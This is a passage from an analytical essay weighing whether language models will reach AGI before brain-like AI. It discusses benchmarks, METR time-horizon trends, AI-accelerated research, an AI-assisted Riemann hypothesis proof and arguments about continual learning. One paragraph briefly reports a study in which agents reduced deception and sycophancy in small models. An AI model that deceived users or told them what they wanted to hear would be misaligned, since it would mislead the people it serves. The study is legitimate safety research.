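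The six systems had similar profiles, with their best results in stored knowledge, language and social cognition, and their worst in planning and in reasoning about actions and objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of them, was nearly two levels ahead of the next system in planning actions, but keeping track of unseen objects remained one of its weakest areas.

The study can't show how far any of these systems is from AGI, because its scale includes no human scores. None of the questions reached the highest level of difficulty on any ability. Most of the six systems were small and inexpensive, and none is among the leaders at the end of 2026.

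Prunty and colleagues also explain why no average is right for every purpose. In some tasks one ability can replace another, as when careful planning makes up for a poor memory of what to do later. In others, such as driving, excellent spatial reasoning can't make up for not having learned the movements. Which average best describes the distance to AGI therefore depends on how common each kind of task is in human work, which ability scores don't measure.

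### Cheap points and expensive points

A percentage score doesn't show how hard the missing points would be to gain. GPT-5 lost seven points for speed, on tasks such as reacting quickly, comparing stimuli and drawing circles with a mouse. Developers might gain several of those points with faster hardware, and few office jobs depend on these skills. The ten points for long-term storage may require a new way of learning, but gaining them would raise the total by a similar amount.

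The weights have the same problem. Hendrycks and colleagues give planning one point out of 100, the same as judging simple patterns in music. Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees which capabilities their main work activities required, and planning was among the most important for nearly every activity. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable and chose equal ones to reward breadth.

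One of their co-authors, Adam Khoja, argued with Hiscott in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025) that gaining the remaining points would mostly take business-as-usual research and engineering. Khoja gave a 50% chance that some system would score at least 95 by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. In a later note on the article, Khoja reported being more confident in this forecast after seeing newer models. A score of 95 requires at least half marks in every ability, so the forecast includes a large improvement in long-term memory. The original paper was more guarded. It listed hallucinations and continual learning, the largest gap, among the grand challenges still to solve, and described a score of 100% within the following year as unlikely.

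### Whether human tests work on machines

A short test can reveal a lot about a person because human abilities go together. Someone who can do calculus can almost certainly count the chairs in a room, so an examiner doesn't need to test counting. The examiner can't make that assumption about a language model and has to test each ability separately.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) measured how strongly different abilities correlate across 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025. In human test batteries, one common factor typically explains 40–60% of the variation in scores. For models released from March 2023 to March 2024, a common factor explained 92% of the variation across four benchmarks. For models released from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived, it explained 64%, and the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.90 to 0.43.

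This may mean that language models' abilities are becoming more uneven as developers train them harder on particular skills, but the evidence is weak. The last group contained only four models, and benchmarks distinguish models less well once they all score near the top. The earlier group's figure is also high partly because its newer models were better than its older ones at everything. Still, if the later figure is roughly right, a good mathematics score is now less predictive of a model's other abilities than it was in 2023.

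Published psychological tests tend to be short, and Prunty and colleagues point out that many of them, or close copies, are probably in the models' training data. A model can then pass a test of understanding other people's beliefs by recognising a familiar story. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording the questions, and Burnell and colleagues recommend keeping them secret.

Two systems can also have the same average score but fail at different tasks. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that one might fail only the hardest tasks and the other only trivial ones. They propose measuring how widely and reliably a model performs, including how its success rate falls as tasks get harder, instead of trying to measure intelligence. This requires no theory of what intelligence is, but somebody still has to decide which tasks to include.

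### The claim that AGI is already here

If language models have already reached AGI, they have reached it before brain-derived AI. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), whose fields are philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science, argued that they have in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and argue that critics demand more of machines than of people. They assume that people are generally intelligent even though no person is good at everything or free of error, and they set aside the view that general intelligence doesn't exist even in humans.

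According to Johnson, who described the argument for the University of California, its proponents sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is ordinary conversation, and in a 2025 experiment judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second is expert performance, such as winning gold medals at olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery, which they don't require because hardly any humans manage it. In their view, leading models have passed the first two.

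The paper also answers several objections. It compares the facts that language models invent to people's false memories, and it notes that the Oracle of Delphi also acted only when prompted. In reply to the objection that models need far more examples than a child does, it argues that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. The chess comparison works for a skill that has already been learned, but it works less well for a job in which the employee must learn something new this month, because there the speed of learning is part of the ability.

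Several philosophers objected to the *Nature* article in comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Daniel Story thought the article used its definition inconsistently. It defines general intelligence by what humans can do, but when an AI lacks one of those abilities, such as controlling a body, it calls the requirement a human-centred bias. Its authors would reply that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. Will Conner suggested that general intelligence might require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations, and found the article's answer about the Oracle too quick. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post on the same article, criticised it for moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they were the same.

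Tim Maudlin raises a deeper objection, that good answers are evidence of intelligence only in combination with what we know about how the answerer produces them. A gigantic table with a stored reply to every possible message could hold a perfect conversation, but nobody would call it intelligent. This matters less for predicting who reaches AGI first than it does in philosophy, because a machine that did all human cognitive work would have reached AGI as most companies define it, however it worked internally. The table is still a useful warning, because any version small enough to build would fail at the first question its makers hadn't anticipated.

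Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus made that warning their main argument in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They hold that AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations, and that success on benchmarks is poor evidence of it. In one experiment they cite, language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings as people did. But when the evidence was sparse or conflicting, the models gave confident verdicts while people tended to withhold judgment. They also dismissed AI's solutions to some open mathematical problems as mostly fast recombination of known techniques. That part of their reply is less convincing now that AI has solved much more famous problems.

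Much of this dispute is about where to set the threshold for general intelligence. A commenter at Daily Nous compared language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that impairs the forming of new memories, and said that such deficits don't mean a person lacks general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues also use the comparison with amnesia, but to show why a system can score 90% and still fall short. Both points are reasonable, since a person who can't remember last week can still be intelligent but couldn't run an accounts department. The *Nature* paper makes a strong case that language models are generally intelligent in the everyday sense. It does not show that they can do the full range of human cognitive work, which would have to be tested on jobs as well as exams.

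Company definitions are just as imprecise. Fletcher and Khan (2026) compared several in *Pathways to AGI*. OpenAI's charter refers to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, and Google DeepMind's definition requires AI to be at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Neither specifies whether those humans are the best at the task, typical adults or people chosen at random. A company could meet one of these definitions years before it met another, even if everyone agreed on what its system could do.

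### Patchable gaps or a missing mechanism

The head-start argument can hold no matter how many gaps remain if developers can close them by improving language models, but it fails if any gap exists because the models lack a mechanism that general intelligence needs. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) draws this distinction and argues that rising benchmark scores aren't evidence that a system has everything general intelligence requires, since the benchmarks don't test for all of it.

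A low score isn't evidence of a missing mechanism. GPT-4 scored zero for auditory processing because it couldn't take in sound, and developers fixed that by adding audio input. It also scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning, which might have looked like a deep limitation in 2023. Two years later, after developers had begun training models on problems with checkable answers, GPT-5 scored seven out of ten. Planning, where Gemini 3.1 Pro leads, is another weak area that improved quickly without a switch to a different kind of AI.

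Long-term memory storage is the best candidate for a missing mechanism, because its score stayed at zero while most other abilities improved. Even so, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding to language models a module that keeps adjusting weights as the system gains experience. One version would train a small set of extra weights alongside the original ones. If that worked well enough, language models would overcome their worst weakness and keep their other abilities.

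The memory tests can't show whether such a repair would satisfy Byrnes. They require a system to recall the ending of a draft novel it read the day before, or to apply a formatting rule from earlier in the week. Software that saves notes and reloads them could pass many of these tests without changing the model. Byrnes doubts that language models can keep building new concepts for months, and a system could earn all ten memory points and still lack that ability.

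## Measured rates of progress and AI's part in them

The moving-target premise is that language-model systems keep improving while a challenger is still looking for its method. The best-known measurements of how fast they improve come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need, instead of scoring separate abilities.

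### How METR measures time horizons

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and had models attempt the same tasks. Models almost always succeed at tasks that take a person a few minutes, and they fail more often as tasks get longer. The researchers fit a curve to these results, which can take the form

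P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here P is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. With b = 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed at 90% of three-hour tasks and 10% of 243-hour tasks. These hours measure how long a person would take, and the model may finish much sooner.

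The longest horizon was about one hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, which is 74 times the 27-hour horizon. Reaching a horizon of one work-year therefore takes about 6.2 doublings, or 22 months at 3.6 months per doubling. The table shows how the date changes with the trend.

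| Trend from November 2026 | Months to a 2,000-hour horizon | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 22 | September 2028 |
| Each doubling 10% quicker than the one before | 17 | April 2028 |
| Each doubling 10% slower than the one before | 29 | April 2029 |
| Doubling every 7 months, METR's older estimate | 43 | Mid-2030 |

Even a correct extrapolation would not give the date of AGI. A model with a 2,000-hour horizon would still fail at half of all year-long tasks, and few employers would accept that. The measured tasks also have clear instructions and checkable answers. A year in a job is rarely one task of this kind, because the employee gets to know the business, takes on unplanned work and learns from mistakes made months earlier. The trend might hold for self-contained projects and still be little evidence about whether language models can slowly build new concepts, which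 Byrnes doubts.

The trend also may not hold. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put the pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Its author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending and could no longer grow as quickly. METR's November figure shows no slowdown so far.

The starting point is uncertain too. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which covers 13 months of progress at METR's current rate. METR had few very long tasks, had often guessed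 how long they would take people, and was running out of tasks that models couldn't do. The best public models have a horizon of 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, close to Cotra's original guess, although the two sets of tasks are not strictly comparable.

### Whether the units mean anything

The research group Epoch AI measures progress more broadly. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale by jointly estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. Epoch reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, it reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic. The previous record was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain is about four months of progress. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the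 new record within days.

The index supports the moving-target premise on a wider range of tests than METR's. But unlike Hendrycks and colleagues' score out of 100, it can't measure how far language models still are from AGI, because no score on it corresponds to AGI.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a more basic problem. No scale of AI ability has equal units, whereas each degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature. Time horizons curve steeply upwards when plotted in hours but form a straight line when plotted in doublings. Neither graph shows whether going from one-month to two-month tasks is as hard as going from one hour to two. It could be easier, since someone who can run a project for a month can often run it for two, or harder, since small mistakes have longer to build up. Nobody disputes that the newer models are better, but a claim about how fast they are improving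 depends on the scale, and a claim that the improvement is speeding up depends on it even more.

### METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR had spent eleven weeks at the company with access to internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

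Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Time horizons don't clearly show the same acceleration either, since they were already growing about tenfold a year at the start of 2026.

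According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the change. It tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, that means Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, instead of 1.9 times. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers".

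The effect on the race depends on whose research AI speeds up. In the earlier worked example, language models were five years from AGI, the last comparable advance came 16 years ago, and a challenger needed two years to scale up, which gave the challenger a 16% chance of winning. If language models double only their own pace, they arrive in two and a half years. That leaves the challenger six months to make its discovery, and its chance falls to 3%. If AI doubles the pace of everything, including the challenger's search and scaling, the race ends sooner, but the challenger's chance is still 16% because all the times shrink by the same factor.

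METR's study is evidence about one company improving its own kind of model. Small laboratories can rent many of the same models, but they can't use Anthropic's secret methods or unreleased models, so the incumbents probably gain more for now.

A shortage of computing power could change that. Tom Davidson thinks AI researchers may not keep accelerating progress without more chips. But in *Updates from METR report* (2026), he argues that a doubling of speed rules out the strongest version of the bottleneck view, in which extra researchers add little because experiments need scarce computation. The bottleneck could still appear later, and some improvements may show up only in very large training runs. If so, plentiful AI researchers would achieve more on methods that take little computation to test, and Byrnes expects brain-like AI to be one of them.

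### Where automated research is strong and weak

AI agents already do some research better than people when the goal is precise. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had agents at Anthropic work on ten measurable faults in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

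In August 2026 a team at Anthropic set Claude agents to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing its known proof in a language called Lean so that a computer can check every step. The agents finished in eleven days. People occasionally commented on priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models choose what to work on by giving them 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asking which was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% by chance. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on 60% is about 10 points either way, so even this model may have been guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

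METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning needs a way to score each attempt, which is hard when a choice of research direction may take years to prove right or wrong. The gap may close, since METR found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

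A challenger needs both kinds of research, deciding which unpromising idea deserves two years of work and then making it run. Current models could do much of the implementation but little of the choosing.

### How AI proved the Riemann hypothesis

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes explained why nobody might have found a much better kind of AI even if one was possible. He compared the problem to the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved in 2025 although a proof would bring $1 million and lasting fame. He wasn't sure that billions of dollars of research would have solved it. He also denied that the long failure implied a complicated proof, since many proofs that look elegant in hindsight took great effort to find. The core of intelligence might likewise be simple but hard to find.

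Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, a formula closely tied to the prime numbers, and states that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on a single line. If it is true, the number of primes up to any given size stays about as close as it can to a smooth estimate.

AI had settled other famous problems earlier in 2026. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when one system of polynomial equations can reverse another. A colleague had suggested the problem, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. In September OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The AI used an approach that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa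 had developed.

The Riemann hypothesis looked much further off. That summer Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Claude failed, but raised a lower bound in a closely related problem about the zeros from 41.6% to 67.2%. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes the company as saying it did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* described the hypothesis as no closer to a solution than a week before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that in July forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and that by November they had moved their estimate only to about 2035.

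On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it. The timeline he released covers less than six weeks, from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. Mathematicians had long known how to prove a version of the hypothesis in a simpler setting. One such proof, by Sergei Stepanov, uses the fact that a function can be zero several times at the same point, but whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this. Alpöge had an idea for combining two approaches in a toy case and guided Claude to the right setting for the full problem. They imitated the repeated zeros with a chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude suggested using √X links for a sum over numbers up to X. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

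He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Volunteers had confirmed that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly this statement, and that several independent checkers accept the logic.

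Nobody knows yet whether the proof will look simple in hindsight, as Byrnes suggested it might. Within five days, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of its original length. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein describes his 265-page guide on the web page *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The guide still relies on 13 statements it does not prove. In December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that leaves out one essential bound.

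### What the proof implies for a new learning algorithm

The proof weakens forecasts based on how long a problem has gone unsolved. Just before it, the problem had gone unsolved for 167 years, so the rule from the earlier section would have given a 0.6% chance of a proof within a year. The rule assumes that the search continues much as before, and here the searcher had changed. A single success picked out afterwards can't show how often this will happen, but decades of failure to work out the cortex are now weaker evidence that attempts in the next decade will fail too.

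It also weakens Byrnes's comparison of language models with research tools such as Google and PyTorch, a programming library, because neither of those suggests the next step in a proof. But Claude did not work alone, and the hardest problem needed the most human direction. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt.

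How far the success carries over depends mainly on what can be tested. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. Researchers can test a learning algorithm by running it, and if Byrnes is right about how much computing that takes, they could test many. At ten chips and two weeks for each full trial, 100,000 chips would test 10,000 candidates at once and about 260,000 in a year.

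But nobody has specified what such an algorithm must do as precisely as mathematicians have stated the Riemann hypothesis. "Learns a job as a person does" leaves open which job, how much help is allowed, and whether saved notes count. With a bad test, a search would find an algorithm that passes but may not learn as a person does. Designing a good test is itself a research problem, and METR's staff found that the tests models designed were useless.

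Partial success is also harder to recognise in a new learning algorithm than in a Lean proof. Lean can check each small step separately, so Claude could build a huge argument from pieces it knew to be correct. A learning algorithm with most of its parts right may do nothing interesting, and Byrnes himself expects the new method to look unimpressive until it is nearly complete. An automated search would then have little evidence of whether it was getting closer.

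Number theorists also have more reliable prior work to build on than researchers studying the cortex. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta* that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, and researchers can rely on nearly all of that work. Byrnes counts dozens of contradictory theories of what the layers of the cortex do. An AI system could read them all in an afternoon and still need new experiments to tell which are true.

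### If language models find their own successor

Byrnes would not much care if language models found the new method themselves, because he regards the period before that discovery as a lesser problem, which most safety researchers are already working on. He expects the AI that follows to be much harder to align with human intentions, whoever or whatever found the method. This is a fair answer about where the danger lies, but it leaves open how long language models would remain ahead.

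Language models might not keep their lead for long. If they reach AGI first, millions of copies could then search for something better at ten times the present pace. The last comparable advance was 16 years ago, so the waiting-time rule would give an even chance of a discovery within 1.6 years instead of 16. If the new method then took two years to catch up, which is Byrnes's upper limit, it would overtake language models in under four years. At a hundred times the present pace, there would be an even chance of a discovery within about two months, although experiments on real hardware might not speed up that much. The head-start argument would have been right about which kind of AI came first, but anyone who had relied on it to prepare only for language models would have had a few years at most to prepare for the other kind.

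Language models could also find the new method before they reach AGI themselves, in which case their head start would have helped brain-derived AI win. Their abilities are uneven enough for this to happen. Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in the same year that lasting memory remained an unsolved problem.

Whether this can happen depends on how much judgment and long concept-building the discovery needs. If it needs a lot of both, a language model that made the discovery alone would have overcome the weakness Byrnes considers permanent. If people supply the judgment, as Alpöge did for much of the Riemann proof, language models could do most of the research that leads to their replacement without reaching AGI themselves.

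## Experiments on learning and novelty

Critics of the increments premise doubt that ordinary improvement will enable language models to learn in a way that lasts and builds on itself, or to handle problems unlike anything in their training data. Byrnes has made the most detailed case that language models lack this kind of learning. François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed a series of puzzle tests, ARC-AGI, to measure how well AI systems handle unfamiliar problems. The best score on the newest test rose from under 1% to 100% during 2026.

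### Why copying a learner does not produce a learner

Byrnes starts with programs that clearly learn, such as the deep Q-network of 2013, which learned to play Atari games. It uses one rule to choose its next move and another to change its weights based on the result. It improves the longer it runs, even without examples of good play.

Byrnes then imagines training a transformer to copy this program. As a deep Q-network learns the game Breakout over a million rounds, from random moves to skilled play, the transformer learns to predict each move. Developers then freeze the transformer's weights, as they do with a language model, and let it play. Byrnes expects it to reproduce the kind of play it was trained on. He doesn't expect it to keep improving over the next ten million moves, as the original would, or to find strategies that weren't in its training data.

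The original improves because its weights change. The frozen copy would have to work out the effect of millions of these changes using only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while it runs. An ideal predictor that considered every possible computer program would eventually find the learning program, but it would need unlimited computing power. Real training only finds the version of the transformer that comes closest to that program.

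Byrnes thinks the same is true of people. A language model can imitate Joe today, and it can imitate Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics. But Byrnes thinks it can't imitate Joe's learning during that month, at least not in a way that would also work for someone who spends years building a field nobody has written about. He extends the claim to reinforcement learning, which also leaves the weights frozen when training ends. In his view, the only practical way to get the result of millions of learning steps is to run them.

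A commenter answered with a paper in which researchers trained a transformer on the learning history of an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent. One graph seemed to show the transformer outscoring the agent. Byrnes suspected that the graph showed only the agent's first 31 attempts, while the transformer had also trained on the agent's later, better play. He compared this to watching a friend take an hour to beat a video game boss and then beating it yourself in five minutes. You would have learned how to beat that boss, but not how to work out the next one's weak point. The commenter agreed that he had misread the graph.

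Another commenter had more success with a much simpler learner. He trained a small network to imitate a standard rule for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. In its usual form, the rule picks the machine with the highest value of

average payout so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of plays and n is the number on that machine, so machines with few plays get a bonus. The network trained on games of 50 plays and went on learning successfully up to the 100th. A frozen network can therefore copy a learning rule and run it for longer than it ever saw. But this rule needs to remember only two numbers for each machine, and Byrnes's argument is about learners with millions of changing weights.

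The commenter's network was also an older type that carries a running memory from step to step, which a transformer lacks. Byrnes accepts that a network with a billion-number memory could in principle imitate another learner, but he doubts that training would ever find the right settings. He proposed a test that could prove him wrong. Researchers would end the training data at a point where the teacher was still improving, then check whether the copy went on to beat every performance in that data.

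### Whether a long context could replace new weights

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that longer context windows might be enough for continual learning. Byrnes answers with another thought experiment. Suppose developers remove linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) and everything that depends on it from a language model's training data, then put several linear algebra textbooks in the model's context window. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books or add anything to the subject.

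His reason is that a transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can use the model's computations on earlier tokens only up to the same depth. A model with 100 layers therefore has about 100 sequential steps between receiving the text and choosing the next token. To understand eigenvectors, a reader must first understand matrices and then matrix multiplication. If none of these concepts is in the weights, the model has to rebuild all of them within those steps, and then do so again for the next token.

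Models that write out their reasoning can do longer calculations, of up to L × T steps for a model with L layers that writes T tokens. However, the last layer's result returns to the first layer only as a token. A choice among 100,000 possible tokens carries at most 17 bits, far less information than the thousands of numbers the model computed to make that choice.

A commenter who debated Byrnes thought that this might still be enough. He argued that a model could write a clear explanation of each new concept, which its early layers could then process quickly. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations that work well for it and to try another when one fails. Byrnes replied that the textbooks already contain good explanations, so the model's notes would only be more textbook material. The commenter conceded that current models are bad at this kind of learning. He also doubted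 that automating AI research would require as many new concepts building on one another as linear algebra does, since the training data already cover statistics and deep learning.

Byrnes's argument shows that a frozen transformer would be a very inefficient way to learn a new field, but not that it would learn too little for AGI. A person may take years to master linear algebra, while most jobs require learning much less, and what they do require can be understood using concepts the person already has.

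External memory faces a similar objection. One commenter asked why a model that records new facts in a database and looks them up later wouldn't count as a continual learner. Byrnes imagined giving Grog, a man from 30,000 BC, a database drawn from 1,000 textbooks and asking him to design a cheaper laser scanner. Grog could look up the safety limit for a pulsed laser, but he wouldn't know what a laser was. Lookup can't replace understanding in an unfamiliar field. The objection is weaker when a model keeps notes on a company's accounts, because the model already understands accounting.

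### The sealed box

Byrnes illustrates real continual learning by imagining a large group of human geniuses sealed in a box for 100 years, with a virtual environment to live in. When someone opened the box, it would contain new sciences and new schools of philosophy. He doesn't think language models in the same box would produce anything comparable, however long their context windows. He adds that the models might match what the humans could do in one minute, because people can't form many new concepts in a minute either.

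Byrnes is comparing trained models with educated adults, and both would start with plenty of knowledge. He can therefore accept one commenter's point that people need data too, and that babies left in the sealed box wouldn't even learn to talk. A better objection is that language models don't work in a sealed box. Their developers retrain them every few months on new text, including text about what earlier models got wrong. One commenter suggested that a model could gather experience in a context of ten million tokens, about a year of a teacher's speech, and that developers could then train the next version on the successful results.

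This arrangement might be enough for a long time in the race to AGI. A company that wants its AI to keep up with a changing field can wait for the next version. But it would not be enough for a system that had to develop a field by itself. People do that kind of work, so an AGI would have to do it too.

### Training a model on its own results

A defender of language models could put the training software in the box too. The models would then generate ideas, train on the best ones and repeat. Byrnes admits that this would be real continual learning, since the weights would keep changing, but he doesn't believe a closed group of language models could invent useful concepts this way and get them into their own weights. A commenter asked why not, citing a new system that seemed to make progress much as human mathematicians do. Byrnes left the question open but pointed out that the system relied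 on Lean to check its proofs, whereas people did mathematics for centuries without such software.

Without a checker, retraining a model many times on its own attempts removes rare ideas and keeps common mistakes. Suppose a model has a valuable idea once in 1,000 attempts, and developers retrain it on 1,000 unselected attempts. There is a 37% chance that none of those attempts contains the idea, so the next version may lose it.

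Suppose the model solves 5% of a set of hard problems, and a perfect checker discards every wrong answer. Its new training data are then entirely correct. If the checker instead accepts every correct answer and one in ten wrong ones, only about a third of the new data are correct. Training a model on its own output can therefore improve or degrade it, depending on how well a person or program can judge the output.

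The mathematics results of 2026 show how far models can go with a reliable checker. Byrnes's doubt remains reasonable for tasks without one, such as judging whether a new concept will prove useful in five years. If a model steadily improved at such judgments by training on its own work, without people marking it, that would be strong evidence against his view.

### Updating weights without losing old skills

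Changing weights during use creates another problem. When developers train a neural network on a new task, it can lose its ability to do earlier ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Let g₁ be the direction in weight space that raises the error on an old task fastest, and g₂ the same for a new task. A small training step of size η on the new task changes the error on the old one by about

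−η (g₁ · g₂)

If the two directions are at right angles, their dot product is zero and the network forgets nothing. If they conflict, the product is negative and the error on the old task rises. If they agree, training on the new task improves performance on the old one.

Larger networks should have fewer conflicts. Two random directions among n weights usually have a cosine of around 1/√n, which is 0.01 for ten thousand weights and 0.00001 for ten billion. Real tasks don't have random directions, but *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on machine-learning research, describes experiments in which wider networks forget less, partly because the directions for different tasks are closer to right angles. Pretraining also reduces forgetting, and its benefit grows with network size.

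The essay also points out that developers train language models in several stages on very different material, which wouldn't work if each stage erased the one before. Even when performance on an old task collapses, the network often still contains the knowledge, and retraining its final layers can recover it. However, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) still lists catastrophic forgetting among the weaknesses of deployed models. The two accounts are compatible, because developers can choose the order of the training material and mix in old examples, while a system that learns during use must take experiences in whatever order they arrive.

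Keeping separate weights for every user would also take a lot of storage. At one byte per weight, a personal copy of a trillion-weight model takes a terabyte, so a million users would need a million terabytes. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) stores only a small correction to the weights. It keeps the original d × d table of weights fixed and adds the product of a d × r table and an r × d table. With d = 10,000 and r = 16, the two smaller tables hold 320,000 numbers in total, compared with 100 million in the full table.

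Sakana AI's quick updates, mentioned earlier, use this technique. A second network takes in a document and immediately outputs the correction. It was trained to predict what thousands of ordinary training steps would have produced. Byrnes called such ideas "cool" but said they weren't real continual learning. A commenter agreed that today's corrections are too small to hold a new field, but saw no reason they couldn't be as large as the model itself.

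Forgetting looks fixable, since larger models and ordinary techniques have already reduced it. According to the essay, language models are weakest at cumulative learning, where each thing learned makes the next one easier. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster and may understand the earlier ones better. A model can often learn a new task from its context, but there's no general method for carrying this knowledge into later work. The essay leaves open whether notes, retrieval and occasional retraining will together be enough, or whether AI needs learning systems that work together on every timescale, as the brain's do. It adds that AI may not need continual learning to produce new insights.

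### Learning new puzzles by retraining

Most of the quantitative evidence on updating a model's weights during use comes from the ARC-AGI tests. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorised answers don't help.

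Many competition entries use test-time training. For each new puzzle, the program makes extra examples by rotating, reflecting or recolouring the pairs it has, then briefly trains its weights on them before answering. Rotation and reflection alone turn three pairs into 24. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that test-time training was among the leading methods in the 2025 contest, whose best entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports, from results released on 4 December, that the 2026 winner scored 91.25% and four teams passed 85%.

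Developers thus choose to freeze a model's weights when running it, and ordinary training methods can change them usefully within minutes. This favours a patch. But such a program needs to learn only a small rule for each puzzle, and it usually discards the changes before the next one. To provide evidence against Byrnes, a system would have to solve its thousandth puzzle more easily because of what it had worked out on the first 999, with no new examples from people.

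### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-3

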